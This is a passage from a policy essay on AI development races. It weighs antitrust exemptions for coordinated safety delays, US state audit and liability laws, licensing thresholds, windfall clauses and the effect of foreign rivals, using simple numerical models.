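- The agreement's exclusive purpose must be to reduce certain serious risks, such as help with weapons, loss of human control or dangerous self-improvement. Other purposes may make up no more than an "insubstantial part".
- Before they start, the companies must send the Justice Department a written notice naming the specific risk and the scope of the delay.
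- If somebody sues, the companies must prove that they acted in good faith and for that purpose.
- The Attorney General can still ask a court to stop an agreement that is likely to increase the risks overall.

The companies would not need the department's approval, and the bill sets no maximum length for a delay. The notices would stay secret from the public, which could protect sensitive details about a model's dangers but would also make it hard for customers and smaller rivals to find out whether a delay had more to do with profit than safety.

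The bill would permit an agreement but wouldn't make anyone keep it. Members would still need a way to detect cheating, and a developer that preferred to race could refuse to join. Because the bill would require naming a specific risk, it would suit a delay for a particular model better than an open-ended promise to go slower.

In June, Representative Bob Latta had proposed adding a similar exemption to the House version of the annual defence bill, in *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026). His text required notice to the FTC as well and let either agency seek to stop unreasonable anticompetitive acts. *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reported that senators had secured a narrow exemption in the defence legislation earlier in the year. The separate bill went to the Senate Judiciary Committee, the last step listed in PolicySoup's *S. 5105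 (119th)* (2026). In mid-November the Chamber's experts were still discussing an exemption as something Congress might pass.

### European and Chinese law

A US antitrust exemption would not protect developers in other countries where they sell their models. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits agreements between companies that limit production or technical development, as an agreement to slow AI development would probably do. It makes an exception for agreements that promote technical or economic progress, but only if consumers get a fair share of the benefit, the restrictions are indispensable and substantial competition remains. An agreement between all the leading developers might not meet the last condition.

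European enforcers have already dealt with a similar case, though in that one rivals agreed to do less to prevent harm, not more. Carmakers worked together on technology to reduce emissions and then agreed not to do better than the law required. The European Commission fined them about $1 billion, according to Clubic. The companies broke the law by agreeing to compete less on how clean their cars would be, not by working together on the technology.

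China's Anti-Monopoly Law likewise prohibits competitors from agreeing to restrict output or the development of new technology, but it exempts some agreements, including some in the public interest. Officials who wanted a slowdown could use those exemptions or order one themselves. The law is therefore probably a bigger obstacle to a slowdown arranged among Chinese developers than to one the government wants.

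### The dispute over an exemption

Supporters of legal protection argue that fear of lawsuits discourages developers from cooperating on safety. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) argues that the risk of antitrust scrutiny deters joint testing, shared information and pooled resources even when they would clearly reduce danger. Lawfare, which argues for safe harbours, adds that the perception of a threat can be enough to deter a cautious company. Google has endorsed the Schiff and Banks bill, according to Senator Jim Banks's office (2026), but the company's statement praises sharing information and setting standards and does not mention joint delays.

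Critics distrust the AI companies' request for an antitrust exemption. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls it a "ruse", though the paper also proposes ways to organise safety talks. David Sacks, formerly Trump's adviser on AI, told the companies to stop pretending that the government must suspend antitrust law "so you can form a cartel" (quoted in Townhall's *Against AI Regulatory Capture*, 2026). The Townhall column argues that large companies can easily absorb the fixed cost of audits, but start-ups cannot. PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver* reports that some lawmakers and smaller technology companies also worry about helping the largest firms.

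The suspicion has a sound economic basis. If every developer agreed to wait an extra month between generations, each model's main sales period of about six months would grow by a sixth, and the companies could spread its training cost over more sales. Their profits could rise even if the extra month made no model safer. Higher profits would also help hold the agreement together, because members would have more to lose by breaking it. The best evidence that the agreement was stable might therefore closely resemble evidence of a cartel.

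Ownership ties add to the concern, because investors with large stakes in AI developers may prefer less competition. Aicentral points out that Microsoft owns about 27 percent of OpenAI, and that Amazon and Google's parent company, Alphabet, have large stakes in Anthropic. Critics also question who would monitor the agreement. Sacks says that METR, which Amodei named as a possible evaluator, is not independent of Anthropic's investors and staff. Rival developers would have little reason to believe a clean report from evaluators they didn't trust.

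The objection that pacing protects established companies from newcomers is weaker when the limit applies only at the frontier. In the pacing outcome of *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, the leader waits while the follower races to catch up, so the gap narrows. A cartel that shields its members would have to hold back followers too, for example through rules that impose the same audits and delays on a start-up with a much less capable model. Limits that begin only at a dangerous level of capability would not hold back such a start-up.

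Much of the dispute comes from using the word "safety" for different kinds of cooperation. The officials argue convincingly that existing law can allow joint tests and warnings about attacks. Their statements give much less reason to think it allows a joint delay, which Mondaq treats as a harder case. Koenig (2026) reported in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* that AI companies had asked for a broad exemption to allow a coordinated slowdown. An exemption for a delay with a named risk, a published test and an end date would be easier to defend than one for a general slowdown, because outsiders could see when the safety reason no longer applied.

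### Whether many firms could agree without the state

Such an agreement would be much harder to keep in a fragmented market, because each developer would have to trust more rivals. If a developer believes that any given rival is 95 percent likely to keep its word, it can be fairly confident in an agreement with just one. In a group of seven, roughly the number of Chinese developers with highly capable models in mid-2026, the chance that all six rivals will keep their word falls to about 74 percent. *Racing to Ruin* does not calculate this case, but lower trust makes racing more likely in its two-firm version.

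Thin margins make the problem worse, because a developer with little profit loses little when an agreement collapses. An open-weight release is visible to everyone at once, so rivals would quickly notice if it breached an agreement on release dates. But the training that preceded the release remains hidden.

Not every firm has to join an agreement to slow down. If three developers are far ahead, the others can keep racing for a while without advancing the frontier. This works only until the others catch up, and some of the leaders' restraint may be wasted if a close rival stays outside. Gan estimates that restraint by one lab achieves 27 percent of what the same restraint by three labs would, which suggests that a partial agreement has some of the value of a full one, but not most of it.

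The American oligopoly has a similar problem on a smaller scale. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group that shares safety information, but SpaceXAI and smaller companies do not, according to Just Security. Support for pacing divides the companies differently, since SpaceXAI's Musk has endorsed it and Meta's Zuckerberg has not. If Chinese developers compete for the same prize, about a dozen firms would have to agree.

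China's record gives little reason to expect developers to show restraint without state involvement. A state think tank helped organise even the voluntary safety commitments of December 2024. Developers kept cutting prices during the campaign against involution, although all of them might have earned more by stopping. Alibaba and ByteDance both withdrew agent features in July 2026 to comply with the same rule.

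A state could help without setting the pace of development, for instance by giving an inspector access to every developer's training records. In the ten-firm example, the agreement would hold if the inspector reliably exposed cheating within three weeks. The developers would still be choosing restraint, but only because the inspector had the legal power to examine all ten companies' records.

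## Rules for competition between developers

Only a government can give an inspector legal access to every developer's records, and it can also change the incentives that make developers hurry. Most proposals would change one of four things: the number of rivals, the size of the prize, the share of the harm that a developer bears, or the cost of testing.

In Gan's model, a lower hurdle means a slower race, so the hurdle gives a rough idea of what such changes could achieve. The table compares two cases. In one, three labs compete for a prize worth three times what each keeps anyway. In the other, ten labs compete for a prize worth half of what each keeps anyway.

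| Change | Three labs, large prize | Ten labs, small prize |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8.3% | 5.7% |
| The winner gives half the prize to outsiders | 5.8% | 4.1% |
| Each lab counts all the hazard it creates | 2.8% | 0.6% |
| Common rule | 0.25% | 0.25% |

Making labs account for all the hazard they create has a larger effect when there are ten labs than when there are three. No existing law fully achieves any of these changes.

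### Testing duties and audits

A testing duty that binds every developer makes it less of a disadvantage to delay a release for testing, because rivals must test too. Illinois has gone further towards such a duty than any other American state. Governor JB Pritzker signed Senate Bill 315 on 6 July 2026, and from January 2028 large developers will need a yearly independent audit, according to National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance*. They must also publish a safety framework and report serious incidents within 72 hours, or within 24 if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

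The auditors will check whether a developer follows its own framework, so a developer that promises little can pass easily. The penalties are also small. The state can fine a developer up to $3 million per violation, according to CBS News' *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark artificial intelligence accountability bill*. If four more weeks of testing would cost a firm $200 million, as in the example, the maximum fine for one violation would be 1.5 percent of what the firm saved by releasing early.

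New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and requires frameworks and incident reports but no audits. Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems* describes the laws of California, New York and Illinois as a national standard in practice, because they cover any developer whose models people in those states can use. OpenAI has published a governance framework designed to match all three laws.

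The European Union's AI Act covers more models, because its strictest duties apply from 10^25 computing operations in training, a tenth of the American threshold. Developers of models above that level must evaluate them, including with adversarial tests, and reduce serious risks. These duties began in August 2025, and under the Act's timetable the European Commission gained the power to fine developers a year later. The maximum fine is 3 percent of the previous year's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For Anthropic, 3 percent of 2025 revenue would be about $138 million.

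None of these laws specifies how many weeks a developer must test. TechNet, an industry group, objected that Illinois would make auditors reach highly subjective judgements without national standards. Random Length News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) reports that a panel advising California's governor, Gavin Newsom, proposed a way to address this in November 2026. The state would set baseline standards itself and require independent testing during training, development and deployment. It could also cap the use of AI to design its own successors, which would directly limit the speed of development. Newsom wants the legislature to act within 30 days, before he leaves office, according to Saxena's *California Governor Seeks Action on AI Safety Bills Within 30 Days*.

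Congress could strengthen or weaken these state rules. The FRONTIER Act, a House bill of July 2026, would have barred states from adding duties on risk disclosure, audits and incident reports. Lori Trahan, one of its two sponsors, later outlined a version that would override only weaker state laws, but she had not released its full text by late November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

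Matt Schruers, who leads the trade group CCIA, argues that differing state rules cost small businesses most (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center replies that Congress could give companies a common standard by matching the strongest state protections. The variation matters less for frontier developers, since a company that sells everywhere can meet the strictest rule.

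A safety-testing duty shared by all developers is easiest to enforce in a concentrated market, where a regulator has only a few large companies to inspect. In a fragmented market, the regulator needs more inspectors, and a single developer it misses can restart the race to cut testing. The duty's main drawback is that it delays models that turn out to be safe.

### Who chooses the auditor

An auditor that depends on its clients may be lenient with them, as New York's emissions testers were. California's Senate Bill 813, signed in September, creates a voluntary scheme of state-approved verifiers. Under the law's text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), a developer may pay its verifier at market rates, but the payment cannot depend on the result. This rule does not stop a dissatisfied developer from hiring another verifier the following year.

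Rif Saurous of METR told California senators that auditors are "under soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the labs, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026). METR used about $400,000 worth of access to AI models to investigate the Hugging Face attack, and OpenAI, the company under investigation, provided that access free (The Next Web's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026)). This doesn't show that METR softened its findings. The California panel suggests that officials consider assigning auditors to developers, which would remove much of the pressure.

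Gillian Hadfield, one of the panel's four members, had proposed a more ambitious scheme with Jack Clark in 2019. In their "regulatory market", the government sets the results it wants and licenses private regulators, and every AI company must hire one. Competition between the regulators would encourage them to invent better tests. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2023), in *Both Eyes Open*, modelled how the government should pay the regulators.

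Companies in this model need regulation because, at some levels of risk, they neglect safety even though they would be jointly better off being safe. If neglecting safety makes a company 1.5 times as fast and the prize is large, the companies are jointly better off being safe once the risk of disaster exceeds about 33 percent, but without regulation they learn to be safe only when it exceeds about 78 percent.

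Each regulator decides whether to invest in good tests, and companies see its choice before making theirs. Suppose a regulator with good tests spends 1 unit more per company than it earns in fees, one with poor tests breaks even, and the government has 2 units to spend per company.

1. If the government pays only for catching unsafe companies, a good regulator frightens its clients into behaving. It then has nobody to catch and loses 1 unit.
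2. A poor regulator catches nobody either, but it breaks even. Regulators therefore choose to be poor, and companies stop taking care.
3. If the government instead pays every regulator except one that has missed unsafe behaviour, a good regulator receives 2 units and ends up 1 ahead.
4. A poor regulator loses its payment once the government finds what it missed, so regulators invest in good tests.

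The second scheme works only if the government can find the misses. If it found half of them, a poor regulator would also end up 1 unit ahead on average, and the government would have to pay more than 2 units to make good tests worthwhile. Bova and colleagues accept that the government must be able to monitor well itself. This is the scheme's main drawback, because the scheme was meant to reduce the government's work.

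The model has 50 regulators and 50 AI companies. In the American oligopoly, a regulator that lost one client might lose a third of its business, so it would have more reason to please each client. A fragmented market makes regulators less dependent on any one client, but it also gives them more small companies to monitor.

### Liability

Liability raises the share of harm that a developer bears. In the four-week example, with no prize at stake, the firm waits if it bears at least a third of the harm. The table above suggests that liability should work especially well among many developers if each of them can pay. A court can collect a large award from Anthropic, but a small company that loses money every year can go bankrupt instead of paying. Liability is therefore weakest in a fragmented market, unless the state requires developers to carry insurance, which is now hard to buy.

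Liability can also discourage a developer from looking for problems, because a worrying test result may become evidence against it. SB 813 partly addresses this by making an approved audit "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case in a lawsuit over harm from AI. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* suggests that courts may treat an audit as a mitigating factor.

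This protection could reduce testing if the audit requires too little. Suppose a firm expects to bear 40 percent of the harm, and four more weeks of testing would cost it $200 million but cut its expected liability by $240 million. It does the testing. If a court would halve the firm's liability because it passed an audit that did not require those weeks, the saving falls to $120 million and the firm releases early. The audit helps only if its standard includes the extra testing.

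### Licences and size thresholds

A licensing rule would require developers to get permission before training or selling a model above a certain level. This would raise the cost of entry and so limit the number of rivals. California's panel proposes licences for auditors but not for developers. Existing laws use size thresholds to decide who has duties. All three state laws cover models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and in Illinois the heaviest duties apply only to developers with over $500 million in yearly revenue.

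According to Shaw Local's *Bill regulating powerful AI models advances* (2026), Jeremy Kudon, who represents start-ups, told Illinois lawmakers that audits would force companies with few or no lawyers to spend scarce money on compliance. His objection is weak against the Illinois law, which exempts companies below a revenue threshold from audits. It would be stronger against a licence that every new developer needed.

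In a fragmented market with low prices, a revenue threshold can be too lenient. MiniMax would have escaped the heaviest duties under a law like Illinois's at its revenue in the first half of 2026, though its sales were growing fast. Computing thresholds also miss efficient developers. DeepSeek's published model size and training data suggest that it trained V3, the model underlying R1, with about 3 × 10^24 operations, roughly a thirtieth of the American threshold. Yet CAISI's testers easily bypassed the safeguards of a version of R1.

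Fixed compute thresholds cover more companies as computing gets cheaper. Mondaq cites a projection that about 30 models will exceed 10^26 operations by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. Many of them will be well behind the frontier by 2030. OpenAI has asked Congress for "capability-based" requirements instead, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). A capability threshold tracks danger more closely, but someone must test a model to find out whether the law covers it.

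### Mergers, partnerships and shares in rivals

Merger control affects the number of rivals. Authorities normally ask whether a merger would harm competition, so longer testing would not by itself count in its favour. A merger would probably do more for safety in China than in America if it pooled scarce chips and left the new company with enough computing power for both speed and safety. It would do less if the company spent all that computing power on a larger training run.

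Companies can form close ties through a partnership without merging. In January 2025, FTC staff reported that Microsoft, Amazon and Google's partnerships with OpenAI and Anthropic had given the cloud companies rights to shares or revenue, and in some cases influence over their partners and access to sensitive information. Britain's Competition and Markets Authority decided in 2024 and 2025 that the three partnerships it examined did not qualify for investigation under its merger rules.

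A developer that owns shares in a rival gains less by overtaking it. Microsoft owns about 27 percent of OpenAI, so if releasing its own model early took $100 million of profit from OpenAI, Microsoft would lose about $27 million of that through its shares. OpenAI has no matching stake in Microsoft, so it has no similar reason to wait. Forcing a developer to sell such shares would restore its full incentive to compete, both on price and on speed of release.

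### The dispute over consolidation

Dziuda argues for fewer, better-funded developers on safety grounds. Ganesh Sitaraman, a law professor at Vanderbilt, argues for the opposite policy in *Antimonopoly and Artificial Intelligence*, warning that monopolies charge more, innovate less and use their money to influence governments. He would separate cloud companies from model developers, require suppliers to treat all customers equally, and make it easier to switch between firms.

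In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (2025), the economist Jean-Paul Carvalho describes an extreme scenario in which governments desperate for growth give AI companies special rules. The companies use this advantage to buy up much of the economy and become part of the security state. They could then cut a country or a disfavoured firm off from systems it depends on. Carvalho considers this outcome unlikely. It also requires the leading companies to keep their advantage, and past changes of leader give some reason to doubt that they would.

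Large firms already influence policy that affects the race. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) recounts that in December 2025, after months of lobbying by Nvidia's chief executive, the Trump administration agreed to let the company sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers. Nvidia does not lead the model market, but it has the kind of dominance that Sitaraman worries about.

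Regulatory capture occurs when companies influence a regulator so much that it serves them instead of the public. The Illinois law, the strictest of the three state laws, is an ambiguous case. OpenAI and Anthropic supported it, and the House passed it by 110 votes to 0. The law exempts small firms from the audits, so the two companies were not simply burdening start-ups. But industry lobbyists had urged lawmakers to create a shared standard, and a law with $3 million fines may suit companies that fear a tougher one.

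Fragmentation does not prevent regulatory capture. Start-ups have lobbyists too, and Chinese city officials who compete to attract AI companies have an incentive to regulate them lightly. A few large companies are easier to inspect than dozens of small ones, but harder to punish. California's panel wants the state to be able to shut down a dangerous model in an emergency. Officials would hesitate to use that power against one of only two suppliers if hospitals and banks relied on it. The threat of a shutdown is more believable when customers have several good substitutes.

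Sitaraman's argument is weaker on testing itself, because he does not claim that new entrants would test for longer, and the innovation he wants from competition is partly the speed that Dziuda wants to limit. Dziuda says little about who would control the remaining companies.

Some antimonopoly rules could both make power less concentrated and discourage racing. Rules that make it easier for customers to switch let a developer that releases late win them back. This reduces the advantage of being first, which can be enough to stop a race in the model by Choi and colleagues. Rules that help new developers enter are harder to judge, because they make power less concentrated but add rivals to the race.

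### Public money and a public developer

A subsidy that depends on testing lowers the net cost of waiting. In the four-week example, the firm that bears a tenth of the harm would need a subsidy of $140 million to make up the difference, which is more than 120 times Hangzhou's largest voucher. If waiting also reduced the firm's chance of winning a $10 billion prize, it would need $640 million.

Conditional vouchers could therefore influence the start-ups in a fragmented market, but would have little effect on its leading developers. In America, government contracts are a more promising tool, since the Defense Department's maximum of $200 million per developer is at least on the right scale. The main drawback is that taxpayers would sometimes pay for tests that a developer would have done anyway, and officials would have to judge whether the tests were any good.

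California's panel suggests funding CalCompute, a public cloud initiative, with a surcharge on the fees that AI companies pay to auditors. This would make audits more expensive and give developers less reason to buy more than the legal minimum.

A public developer that competed carefully could reduce private firms' incentive to hurry. CalCompute and the public cloud that Sitaraman favours would instead make computing power cheaper, which mainly helps other developers to enter. A public developer would be very expensive, judging by the sums that Anthropic has raised. It would add a competitor to an oligopoly, but in a fragmented market it could take over existing teams and their chips instead. Politicians might also push it to win, as South Korea's ministry does with the teams it funds.

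### Sharing the winner's gains

Under a windfall clause, each developer promises to give away much of any enormous profit it makes from AI. This shrinks the prize. O'Keefe and colleagues proposed the idea in 2020, and *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* adds it to the Armstrong model. If the winner gives away a share τ (tau) of its gains, the developers behave as though their enmity were

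e × (1 − τ)/(1 − τw).

Here w measures how little a developer values the donations, from 0 (as much as its own money) to 1 (not at all).

When two developers know each other's capabilities, and μ and e are both one half, the risk of disaster is 67 percent. If w is 0.2, a promise to donate half the prize lowers the risk to 45 percent, and a promise to donate 90 percent lowers it to 12 percent. The developers also gain, because a disaster would leave them with nothing. On a scale where winning safely is worth 1, each can expect 0.25 without a promise, 0.42 with the smaller promise and 0.70 with the larger one.

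The result depends heavily on w. If w is 0.8, donating half the prize lowers the risk only to 60 percent and leaves each developer with 0.19, so neither would sign. Companies would therefore need to care about the causes that receive the money, and a Chinese developer might care little about causes chosen in California.

The clause would take effect only if every competitor signed, so no company would give up its gains alone. Three developers might all sign, but agreement would be harder among a dozen, any one of which could block it. Signatories must also trust the winner to pay, even though a company with an enormous advantage might be able to obstruct the courts. Shareholders who bought Anthropic's stock in the hope of such profits would probably object before payment became an issue. A tax on extreme profits would not need unanimous consent, but a government can impose it only on companies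 within its jurisdiction.

### A rule that stops at the border

A national testing rule can fail if it gives the advantage to a less careful foreign developer. Suppose three American developers and one foreign developer each have a 25 percent chance of winning. If the risk of catastrophe is 10 percent when an American developer wins and 20 percent when the foreign one does, the overall risk is 12.5 percent.

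A new rule then delays only the Americans. One month of extra testing lowers their risk to 5 percent, and a year lowers it to 2 percent. If the foreign developer sees its chance and hurries, its own risk rises to 30 percent. With Gan's contest sensitivity, the overall risk is:

| American delay | Foreign developer does not react | Foreign developer hurries |
|---|---|---|
| One month | 9.0% | 11.6% |
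| One year | 10.1% | 14.6% |

The one-year rule increases the risk if the foreign developer hurries, because the delay raises that developer's chance of winning to 45 percent. The one-month rule raises that chance to only about 26 percent, so it reduces the risk whether or not the foreign developer hurries. A rival that started several months behind would gain less from either delay.

A government can also apply its rule to foreign companies that sell in its market, as the three American states do. Developers that want those customers then have a reason to comply. This approach works less well for open-weight models, because people can keep using a model after its developer has left the market.

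There is little evidence on how foreign rivals would respond to a long delay, because no country has yet imposed one on its own developers. Chinese developers have adapted to American limits on chips by renting computing power in overseas data centres, and the Commerce Department issued a rule against this in November 2026, according to Lau and colleagues. The renting shows that Chinese developers will work around a restriction aimed at them, but not that they would speed up if American companies had to test for longer.

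The timing of GLM-5.2's release suggests that Zhipu took advantage of the suspension of Anthropic's models, though it must have started work on GLM-5.2 well before then. But Zhipu's staged release of GLM-5.3 followed Anthropic's example with Mythos, so Chinese developers may copy restraint as well as exploit it.

Governments respond to foreign rivals too. Soon after DeepSeek's breakthrough in early 2025, Vice President JD Vance criticised "excessive regulation" at a summit in Paris. Sitaraman worried that these two events would persuade policymakers to leave America's largest AI companies unregulated. If politicians reason this way, a foreign competitor can lead them to weaken a testing rule even before domestic developers lose any customers.
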